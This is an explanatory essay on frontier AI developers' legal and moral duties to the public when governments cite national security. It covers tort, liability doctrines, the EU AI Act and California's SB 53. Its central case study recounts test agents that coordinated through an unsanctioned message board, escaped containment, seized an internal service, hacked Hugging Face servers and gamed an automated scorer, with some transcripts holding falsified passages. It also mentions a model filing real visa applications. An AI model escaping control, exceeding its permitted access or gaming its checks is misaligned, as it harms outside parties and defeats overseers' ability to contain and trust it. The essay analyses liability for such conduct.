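# AI developers' duties to the public when the state invokes national security

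## What the question asks and how to work through it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known American ones. They sell the same model to customers as different as hospitals and defence ministries, and current models operate computers as well as answer questions. A fault or misuse can therefore injure people who never dealt with the company. Governments also regard these models as strategic assets, and some officials argue that holding a developer back would help a rival state. A lawyer or moral philosopher examining an injury starts from what the company owed the injured person, while a security official starts from what the state needs from the company. The question is what happens to the company's duty when these starting points conflict.

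In an invented case, a developer sells one model to a hospital chain and a defence ministry. The hospitals use it to write discharge instructions, and the ministry uses it to plan the movement of spare parts. The model writes one patient's instructions without the warning that a new drug causes drowsiness. The patient takes the drug, falls asleep while driving and hits a cyclist. The company's testers had seen the model omit similar warnings, but managers released it on schedule. When the cyclist's lawyer writes to the company, a minister tells reporters that slowing the developer would help a rival state.

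Both halves of the story have real counterparts. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model under test that could not load a practice copy of a US government form, found the real one on a live State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and nobody was hurt, so the case shows that models act on outsiders unprompted, but it is not evidence of injury. The minister's argument is even more familiar. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former official in its title, warned in June 2026 that overregulation could make the United States lose a lead over China of six to nine months.

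### What a duty is, and where duties come from

A duty is a requirement to do something, or refrain from it, that another party is entitled to insist on. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued in 1913 that in law, whenever one person has a duty, another holds a matching claim. A full statement of a duty therefore specifies who owes it, to whom, and what conduct it requires. "The company should take safety seriously" doesn't specify who is owed the duty. "The company must take reasonable care that its model does not put road users in the path of sedated drivers" identifies road users as the people owed the duty, which explains why the cyclist has a complaint that a statistician who notices a rise in accidents does not.

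The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025, defined a duty of care as a standard of conduct that national or EU law sets to prevent damage to protected interests such as life. Common-law courts, by contrast, tend to ask first whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty, and only then what standard applied.

Duties reach a developer by five routes, and the same conduct can breach several at once.

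Moral duties can exist without a statute or court ruling. Managers who knew about the dropped warnings had a reason to fix them even if no law required it. The gap between moral and legal duty is already a practical problem. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the account of a user in British Columbia over concerning behaviour and, after internal deliberation, decided not to notify the authorities. People were arguing over what OpenAI should have done well before any court had settled what the law required of it. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior 2026) proposes a legal duty on AI firms to protect or warn, by analogy with a 1976 California ruling that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten.

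Tort law is the part of civil law under which injured people sue for compensation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that tort law gives everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not come from a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it, so the cyclist may have a claim against a company she has never paid. Whether she wins depends on whether the company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care.

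A statute can create a duty that tort law lacks, or spell out one that tort law leaves vague. The Take It Down Act, for instance, requires covered platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid report. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), the United States has no single comprehensive federal AI law, and most of the activity is in the states, where members of 46 legislatures had introduced more than 1,800 AI-related bills by July 2026. Congress has also fought over the phrase "duty of care." Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) contrasts a Senate bill that would make platforms use reasonable care in designing features that increase minors' engagement with a House-passed bill, the KIDS Act, that left such language out. Leaving a duty out of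 a statute does not by itself repeal the duty in tort law.

A contract creates duties between its parties. If the developer promised the hospitals that its model would never omit a drug warning, the hospitals can sue when the model omits one. The cyclist usually cannot, unless the contract was meant to benefit people like her.

Voluntary pledges are the weakest kind of duty and the easiest to mistake for law. On 29 September 2026 several large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). They pledged to run internal controls, have internal teams check them, bring in outside auditors, and give the audit reports to an independent board committee for review. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism;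 President Trump called it "morally binding". In December the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying only that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

Pledges can gain legal weight, though. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, and *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care* (Schildkraut, 2026) raises the possibility that courts will treat the accord this way. If every other large developer hires an auditor, the cyclist's lawyer will want to present that to the jury as evidence against the one that did not.

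### Who the public is

"The public" covers at least four groups, and a security claim bears on each of them differently.

Users are the people who work with the model or receive its output, such as the nurse and the patient. They may have accepted terms of service that narrow what they can claim. Bystanders, such as the cyclist, have accepted no terms, so no contract limits the general duty of care towards them.

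The moral argument for care applies equally to people abroad, who can suffer the same injury from the same model. Their legal position is weaker, because they must find a court that will hear them and a body of law that applies. They also have no vote in the country whose government is making the strategic judgement. When an American official weighs American safety against an American lead, it is not obvious that a Canadian cyclist's safety counts at all.

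Future victims are the easiest group to overlook, because nobody can name them when the company decides to release a model. In the standard example, which the moral philosopher Derek Parfit gave in 1984, someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later. Leaving the glass there was wrong even though the child did not yet exist. Tort law can compensate such victims only after they are injured, so any earlier protection has to come from a regulator, the deterrent effect of lawsuits, or the company's own conscience.

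Some harms fall on the public as a whole. A model that floods an election with false reports may cause no injury that a personal-injury court would recognise. The law has one old category for shared harms, public nuisance, which means interference with a right the whole community holds. Axios lists "dangerous public nuisance" among the allegations in a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI.

### Ranking a risk and denying it

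A government ranks a risk below its strategic interests when it accepts that the risk is real but still chooses a policy that leaves more of it in place to protect those interests. Suppose that slowing a developer would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%, avoiding $100 million in expected harm. A government that puts the strategic cost of delay at $500 million will decline to slow the developer even if it fully accepts the 2% estimate, whereas a government that denies the risk disputes the estimate itself.

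The difference between denial and ranking matters because different evidence bears on each claim and each affects developers' duty differently. Denial, if correct, undercuts the duty, because an injury that nobody could foresee does not usually give rise to liability. Ranking concedes that the harm is foreseeable and leaves open who should pay for it. A state can want its developers to move fast and also to compensate the people they harm, and the $500 million figure does not settle whether they should pay that compensation.

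Real statements mix the two. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is an example of ranking, because it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" while acknowledging that advanced AI brings new national security considerations. Trump took both positions in a social media post that NDTV Profit's *'More Of A Hoax Than Climate Change'* describes, dismissing warnings about AI as alarmism and also promising that "we will be careful". In PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), the president makes a different claim, that winning the race would itself help to address the risks. On that view, speed lowers the 2%, a prediction that evidence could support or refute.

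Others dispute the ranking on its own terms. *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (The Conversation, 2026), by a scholar of international relations and technology, argues that an unregulated American AI industry threatens US security more than a Chinese surge would. If that is right, the $500 million should count in the opposite direction.

### The five security instruments

A government can change what a developer owes the public on national security grounds only through one of five kinds of legal act.

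1. Exemption or preemption. An exemption takes certain actors or uses outside a duty, as the EU's AI Act does for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order against "varying State laws", but displacing a state statute generally takes an act of Congress or a rule that an agency makes under one. Scope matters too: Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that a reworked bill, the FRONTIER Act, would preempt only state AI laws less stringent than itself.
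2. Contract term. A government customer can write its needs into the purchase, for example through an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use a model for every purpose the law permits. Such a term binds the company to its customer and does not, on its own, take anything away from a stranger. In the United States a supplier that built a product to government specifications may also have the government contractor defence, which can defeat state tort claims.
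3. Compulsory order. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President compel companies to prioritise orders needed for national defence.
4. Secrecy claim. Under the state secrets privilege the US government can keep evidence out of a civil case because disclosure would harm national security. The duty survives, but the proof may not. Only the government can assert the privilege, so a developer cannot claim it for itself.
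5. Exclusion of a supplier. A supply chain risk designation lets US agencies shut a company out of government systems, and it is the instrument at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. Exclusion excuses nothing. It raises the price of keeping to a duty that the government dislikes.

A bare statement of priority is none of these. A reader can tell them apart by asking what the text is, under what authority it was issued, whom it binds and which duty it changes. The minister's remark about the rival state fails the first question. Executive Order 14409 is a formal document, but on one important point it imposes no duty. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it only "encourages" developers to give the government and certain infrastructure operators 30 days of access before release, so a developer may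 lawfully decline. Sometimes outsiders cannot answer these questions. When Conner (2026) examined what he called a de facto licensing system for AI models in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had not published the framework behind it.

### The order of work

Someone who has to judge a case can take it in four steps.

1. Find the duty. Say who owed what to whom, and by which of the five routes. The developer owed the cyclist reasonable care in tort and, on most moral views, a good deal of candour about the fault its testers had found.
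2. Identify the instrument, and check that it reaches this harm. The ministry's contract covers spare parts, and the injury came through the hospitals. On these facts the government has produced no instrument at all.
3. Ask whether the instrument defeats the duty, morally first and then legally. Taking the law first invites the inference that a company with a good defence did nothing wrong. A shield from lawsuits can leave the moral duty exactly where it was.
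4. Find who can enforce what remains. The cyclist may sue, the hospitals may sue on their contract, and a state attorney general or a regulator may have powers of their own. She also has to learn that the model was involved. The reporting process that US officials began to design in October 2026 runs from the labs to federal officials, on Hoefer's account, and a report that stops there does not help her.

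Small changes in the facts change the answer. If a ministry lorry had hit the cyclist while following a route the model planned, the second step would turn up a contract, perhaps government specifications, and possibly a secrecy claim.

### Treating a priority as a defence

The most common mistake is to treat a political priority as a legal defence. The company's lawyer cites the minister, who cites the rival state, and the cyclist concludes that she has no case. But a defence has to come from a statute, a doctrine or a binding order, and the American officials most enthusiastic about the race have not offered one. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sacks both favour existing liability law over new rules. The Super Intelligence Force, the federal AI task force that Trump created in autumn 2026,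 told companies in October to "remedy any and all harm" from incidents involving their models. Guidance that the Department of Justice (2026) announced on 3 December applies existing law to AI and leaves existing obligations in place. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the guidance "creates no new legal obligations".

Priorities matter mostly at the fourth step, where an agency that wants developers to move fast may open fewer cases against them. The Justice Department can apply such preferences through its AI task force. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open AI investigations or seek charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The memorandum that sets out this rule also directs the task force to recommend enforcement priorities that "preserve public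 safety". None of this affects the cyclist's private lawsuit.

Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair or socially undesirable, and the minister's remarks might also sway a judge in that direction. The company would still have to argue that nobody could have foreseen a dropped drug warning, even though its own testers' reports would be in evidence.

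## Whether tort law already gives the public a claim

The cyclist's lawyer would begin with negligence. In an American court, the cyclist would have to show that four things are all more likely than not to be true: the developer owed her a duty of care, it breached that duty by taking less than reasonable care, the breach caused her injury, and the injury is of a kind that courts compensate. National security is not one of the four, so a developer that wants to rely on it has to use it to contest one of them or find a separate defence, such as the government contractor defence.

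The cyclist's case is invented, but OpenAI has published a detailed account of a real event that raises the same issues. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers and had no part in the test.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The test used agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task with software tools and little supervision. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure everything the models could do.

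OpenAI described the events in a technical report that August. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and some used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed examples of both late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

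The next day, agents got back on the internet through a previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. It did not find evidence that the intruders were its agents until 20 July.

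Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board and about 700 in the attack. They did not examine what OpenAI's staff knew. Their remit excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The evidence about what the company knew therefore comes from the company itself, and a lawyer for Hugging Face would want the internal messages behind it.

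### Duty

OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care under ordinary tort principles. A hacking test that escapes endangers anyone whose computer it can reach, and Hugging Face was an obvious potential victim because it hosts the kind of material that such tests use. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm that escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought it plausible that existing law would make the developer liable.

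Judges can make exceptions to the general duty. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) lists considerations that can justify one, including how foreseeable the harm was, how blameworthy the conduct was, and how imposing a duty would affect the community. The minister's remark about the rival state fits best under the last of these. But California judges decide on exceptions for whole categories of conduct, not individual defendants. The developer would have to persuade a court that AI companies in general owe strangers no care when they test or release models, which is much more than any American official has asked for. English judges can also decline to recognize a duty in a new kind of case, because they ask whether it would be fair, just and reasonable.

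Duty is harder to establish when a person deliberately uses the model to hurt someone. The common law does not generally require a defendant to control a third party or warn about them, unless the defendant has a special relationship with that person or the victim, as a therapist has with a patient. Plaintiffs answer that a developer did more than fail to intervene, because it built the tool and let the attacker use it. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts now tend to ask whether the misuse was foreseeable, and treat unforeseeable misuse as an intervening cause that ends liability. AI companies weaken the argument that misuse was unforeseeable each time they publish a warning about it. Some courts, however, have refused on policy grounds to hold gun makers liable even for foreseeable misuse.

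The nuclear industry offers plaintiffs a better comparison, because its operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to put adequate security in place. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to argue that AI companies should answer for downstream misuse. The analogy is limited because a nuclear operator controls a fenced site, while a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users whom its developer cannot vet.

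### Rulings on developers' duty in 2025 and 2026

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go forward. Conway held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty, because a company that releases such a chatbot creates a foreseeable risk of harm. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where the judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had tested those facts. A trial judge's ruling also binds no other court.

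OpenAI is now asking another Florida federal court for the opposite result. Victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and their families, allege that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A ruling on that motion would directly address bystanders' claims.

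Many of these cases may depend on what the developer knew. In August 2025 a ChatGPT user killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and a second suit followed in federal court. OpenAI asked Chief Judge Richard Seeborg to halt the federal suit until the state case finished, but he refused in April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* explains that he saw real differences between the suits, since a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The order is procedural, but it hints at a difficulty for bystanders, who may need to prove that OpenAI knew its chatbot could make users dangerous to other people, not only to themselves.

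A plaintiff who has told the company about a dangerous user has a stronger argument. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to write defamatory reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. Her complaint, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), alleges that she named him to OpenAI, described the reports and asked it to step in. OpenAI says it suspended the account when it first learned of the situation. A San Francisco judge ordered it to keep the account blocked and to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order protects her while the case is pending but does not decide whether OpenAI owed her a duty.

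Most other claims are still pending. In February 2026 a California court assigned twelve suits against OpenAI to one judge, who will handle the questions they share, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thinking. Coordination is not a ruling on the merits of those claims.

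### Breach and the Hand formula

Following industry practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. In 1932 an American court held tugboat owners at fault for losing cargo in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tugs lacked them. Kierans and colleagues cite the case because the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the cargo.

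Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, turned the comparison into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether leaving it unattended was careless. Under Hand's formula, a defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. Since few precautions remove a risk altogether, the useful version compares B with the reduction in expected loss. In the earlier example, slowing the developer avoided $100 million in expected harm, so the formula would require it at any cost below that sum. Juries rarely see the formula. Judges usually tell them to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and lawyers use Hand's terms to argue about the answer.

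P, the probability of harm, is the difficult number to estimate for AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but a new model has no accident record, and the previous model's record may be a poor guide because the new one can do more. P also depends heavily on how the company sets the model up. After the breach, OpenAI reran its models on ExploitGym and found that using ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and tooling could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An estimate from one set-up could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred in another.

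We also can't estimate the total risk by multiplying a single agent's risk by the number of agents. The July agents shared what they learned, so one agent's discovery became available to hundreds. Their behaviour also varied with the task. ExploitGym has 898 problems, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A tester who sampled only solvable problems would have seen much less misconduct. The developer holds most of the data needed to estimate P, but the injured person has the burden of proof.

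A plaintiff does not always need a precise figure, though. If B is small, a rough P will do, and by 7 July OpenAI had much better than a rough one. Its agents had already reached the internet against its wishes and taken over an internal service. The precautions it skipped look cheap beside that record:

- It could have stopped the run on 27 June, at the cost of some delay to a test.
- It could have kept cyber tests closed after 5 July until it understood the message board.
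- It could have extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had focused on internal coding work, to research runs. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI has a reasonable reply, since it fixed the flaws it knew about before restarting and the agents then found a new one. It also calls the incident the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped what the message board meant. The leaders' lack of understanding is a weak defense in court, because the law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn on the job. The new flaw is a better defense, but a limited one. OpenAI could not have patched a flaw it had not found, but it knew that these agents hunted for flaws and relied on much the same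 barrier again, so a jury could well find a breach.

Nor would it help much to show that rivals ran the same risk. Anthropic and Meta both said after the July attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The tugboat owners also argued that they had followed their industry's usual practice, and they were still held liable.

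The government's security claim could enter the Hand formula through B, the burden of taking a precaution. Courts may count the social value of what a precaution holds up, so a developer could argue that delay would shrink the country's lead over China. Only the delay that this precaution would have caused counts. Holding back a cyber test for some days in July looks small next to a lead that Sacks puts at six to nine months. The argument would carry more weight against a plaintiff who says the company should never have trained the model.

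Some lawyers have tried to show breach without estimating P. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached her off her seizure medication before her death. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their central argument. They say that OpenAI's published rules let no user override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text but gave medical guidance a weaker status, and that if the company could build a hard limit for copyright, it could have built one for prescriptions. This is a good argument about engineering cost, but it leaves out the other part of B, the help that people would lose. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. The allegations remain unproven.

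In May 2025 a Georgia judge granted OpenAI summary judgment, a win without trial, in a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an accused embezzler. Among other reasons, she found no evidence that OpenAI had fallen short of reasonable care. She reasoned that faulting the company merely for releasing a model that makes mistakes would amount to liability without fault. A judge might demand more care where the risk is bodily injury, but a plaintiff would still have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take.

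### Causation, and the developer's share

The plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that it was foreseeable enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. If the patient never read his discharge instructions, the missing warning made no difference, and the cyclist's claim against the developer fails on the first requirement.

The plaintiff may not have to explain why the model left the warning out, though people often assume she would. Explaining it would be difficult, as the Hugging Face investigations show. OpenAI described its agents as cheating by looking for the answers online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Those researchers had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, but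 the transcripts were so long that they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read them. Roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified.

Much of this disagreement would not matter in a negligence case, where the question is whether the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. OpenAI's statement about paging its security team nearly settles that question, but a jury might not be allowed to hear it. California bars plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because allowing it would discourage repairs. A lawyer for Hugging Face would argue that the statement is part of the investigation, not the repair, but could lose.

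Motive and instructions matter more when a developer blames somebody else for what its model did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents. In July it was still clear who was responsible, because OpenAI built the models, set the task and ran the test. Usually a deployer, the business that puts the model to work, chooses the instructions. The hospital chain, for example, decided to send patients model-written leaflets, perhaps without a pharmacist's check. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, who says it "remains unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm or share that responsibility with users.

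Two companies can both be legal causes of one injury, and a jury can assign each a percentage of the blame. The contract between developer and hospital may then decide which of them ultimately pays. But courts lack practice in setting the percentages when a general-purpose model fails inside someone else's system. Many victims will never get to a jury. As van der Merwe and colleagues observe, a person whose bank login a criminal has stolen may not find out that an AI model was involved.

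### Damage

If the cyclist has a broken leg, courts will readily treat that as a harm they can compensate. Hugging Face would have a harder time recovering its losses, which, as far as is publicly known, are staff hours, replaced credentials, copied code and perhaps some lost trust. Under the economic loss rule, a negligence plaintiff usually cannot recover financial losses that do not result from injury to a person or damage to property. In 2019, California's supreme court applied the rule to businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes near Los Angeles. The businesses could not recover those losses in negligence, even though it was foreseeable that the leak would be ruinous for them.

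Whether running code on someone's server counts as property damage is debatable. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a case about a related tort, the same court rejected Intel's claim because a former employee's mass emails had not harmed or slowed its computers. Hugging Face could make a stronger case than Intel did, since the intruders took full control of at least one machine. It might also do better suing under its contract with OpenAI, which was a customer, or under an anti-hacking statute. The breach did little measurable harm to ordinary members of the public, and most of them have no negligence claim, however careless OpenAI was.

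This may explain the form of the first lawsuit. On 29 September 2026, LASST, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws, neither of which requires it to prove negligence. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent responding to the incident, and that Hugging Face is not a party. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order to stop further hacking and that OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

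Damages are a limited deterrent against very large harms because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Once the possible loss exceeds that amount, a larger loss does not increase the threat. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability because it would be "enormous", and that a final judgment can take years or even decades.

### Product liability

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. A plaintiff can claim that the product was defectively designed or lacked a proper warning. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents of Adam Raine, who sued OpenAI over their son's death, rely on the first test. Bystanders can sue as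 well as buyers, so the cyclist could bring a claim.

The best argument for relying on tort law is that it can put the burden of proof on the AI developer, which holds the test results. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This applies only if software counts as a product, which judges have disagreed about for years. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought the most common answer was no, unless the software came inside a physical object. Judge Conway's 2025 ruling partly went the other way, treating a chatbot app as a product where the complaint concerned its design but not where it concerned the ideas the chatbot expressed.

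The best argument against tort claims over chatbot answers is that a harmful answer arises from a particular conversation, whereas a defect in a ladder is there whoever climbs it. A design change that prevents the harmful answer may also spoil a useful one for someone else. Judges would be redesigning a general-purpose tool in response to individual tragedies, and some of their orders would restrict speech. This objection is weaker when the developer had a specific fix available and chose not to release it.

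The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a court can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not. In California, product liability does not suit the July breach either, because OpenAI was testing the models and had not sold anyone the research model that did most of the damage.

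### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities, such as blasting with dynamite, stay dangerous even when everyone takes care. Tort law applies strict liability to them, so anyone who does them pays for the resulting harm however careful they were. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that running advanced AI belongs in the same category. Developers say that their models are getting better at hacking and that no guardrail is perfect, so some risk to other people's systems will remain. Strict liability would make the companies that profit from the risk pay for the harm it causes. It would also spare juries from working out what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months.

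An economic argument also supports strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider running fewer dangerous tests. Strict liability gives it a reason to do so by making it pay for those accidents.

Porcaro concedes that courts developed the doctrine for physical injury and property damage, not stolen data or lost money. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges are reluctant to extend it to new activities, and usually refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable once a dangerous object has left its control. That last limit would protect a developer whose released model someone else misuses, but not OpenAI in the July case, since the agents were running in its own test environment.

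The strongest objection to strict liability comes from the facts of the breach. Courts ask whether reasonable care could have made the activity safe, and if it could, they apply negligence instead. OpenAI's own report describes a breach that better monitoring would have flagged more than a day in advance. The more convincingly a plaintiff shows that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, the weaker the argument that hacking tests warrant strict liability, as blasting with dynamite does. A lawyer can plead both theories, but on the present evidence Hugging Face has a better case in negligence. The weakest part of that case is proving damage that the law recognises, which strict liability would also require.

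## Statutory duties and their national security exemptions

Negligence and strict liability apply only after an injury. Legislators in Europe and three American states have passed laws that apply earlier, when a developer trains a model or offers it to customers. Most of these laws require companies to document how they manage severe risks, publish part of that documentation, and report serious incidents to an official. Each law also allows national security to override some duties.

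### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes AI systems, which are finished products such as a hospital's discharge-letter tool, from general-purpose AI models, which other businesses use to build systems. Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give those businesses the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

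Kierans and colleagues explain that Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk additional duties: to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft.

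The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An injured person cannot claim compensation under the Act, but she can complain to a national regulator or, if her case qualifies, sue under the Product Liability Directive.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched and exempts any AI system sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The type of organisation makes no difference, so a private contractor can rely on the exemption, while a defence ministry's payroll software probably falls outside it. No official has to certify the purpose in advance. The supplier and its customer judge it themselves, though a regulator or court can later disagree.

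### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed on the first day. Signing alone does not bind a state, but a state that ratifies the convention must apply it to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also address the risks that other private companies create, by any means that fit the treaty's aims.

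A developer therefore has no direct duties under the convention, which sets no fines. Victims have to use the remedies their own country provides.

Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention altogether. It doesn't require a state to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that the state still respects international human rights law and its own democratic institutions. An intelligence agency's use of a model can therefore fall outside the convention, but the exemption doesn't release the state from human rights treaties it has already joined.

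### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. That is ten times the EU threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, counted with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

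- publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from using its models internally;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another schedule it chooses;
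- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter report with each model. No frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report dangers.

Catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The cyclist's injury falls far short of this. A "critical safety incident", however, includes loss of control of a model that causes any bodily injury. One person's broken leg would qualify if the model had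 escaped control, but omitting a drug warning is an ordinary error and not a loss of control.

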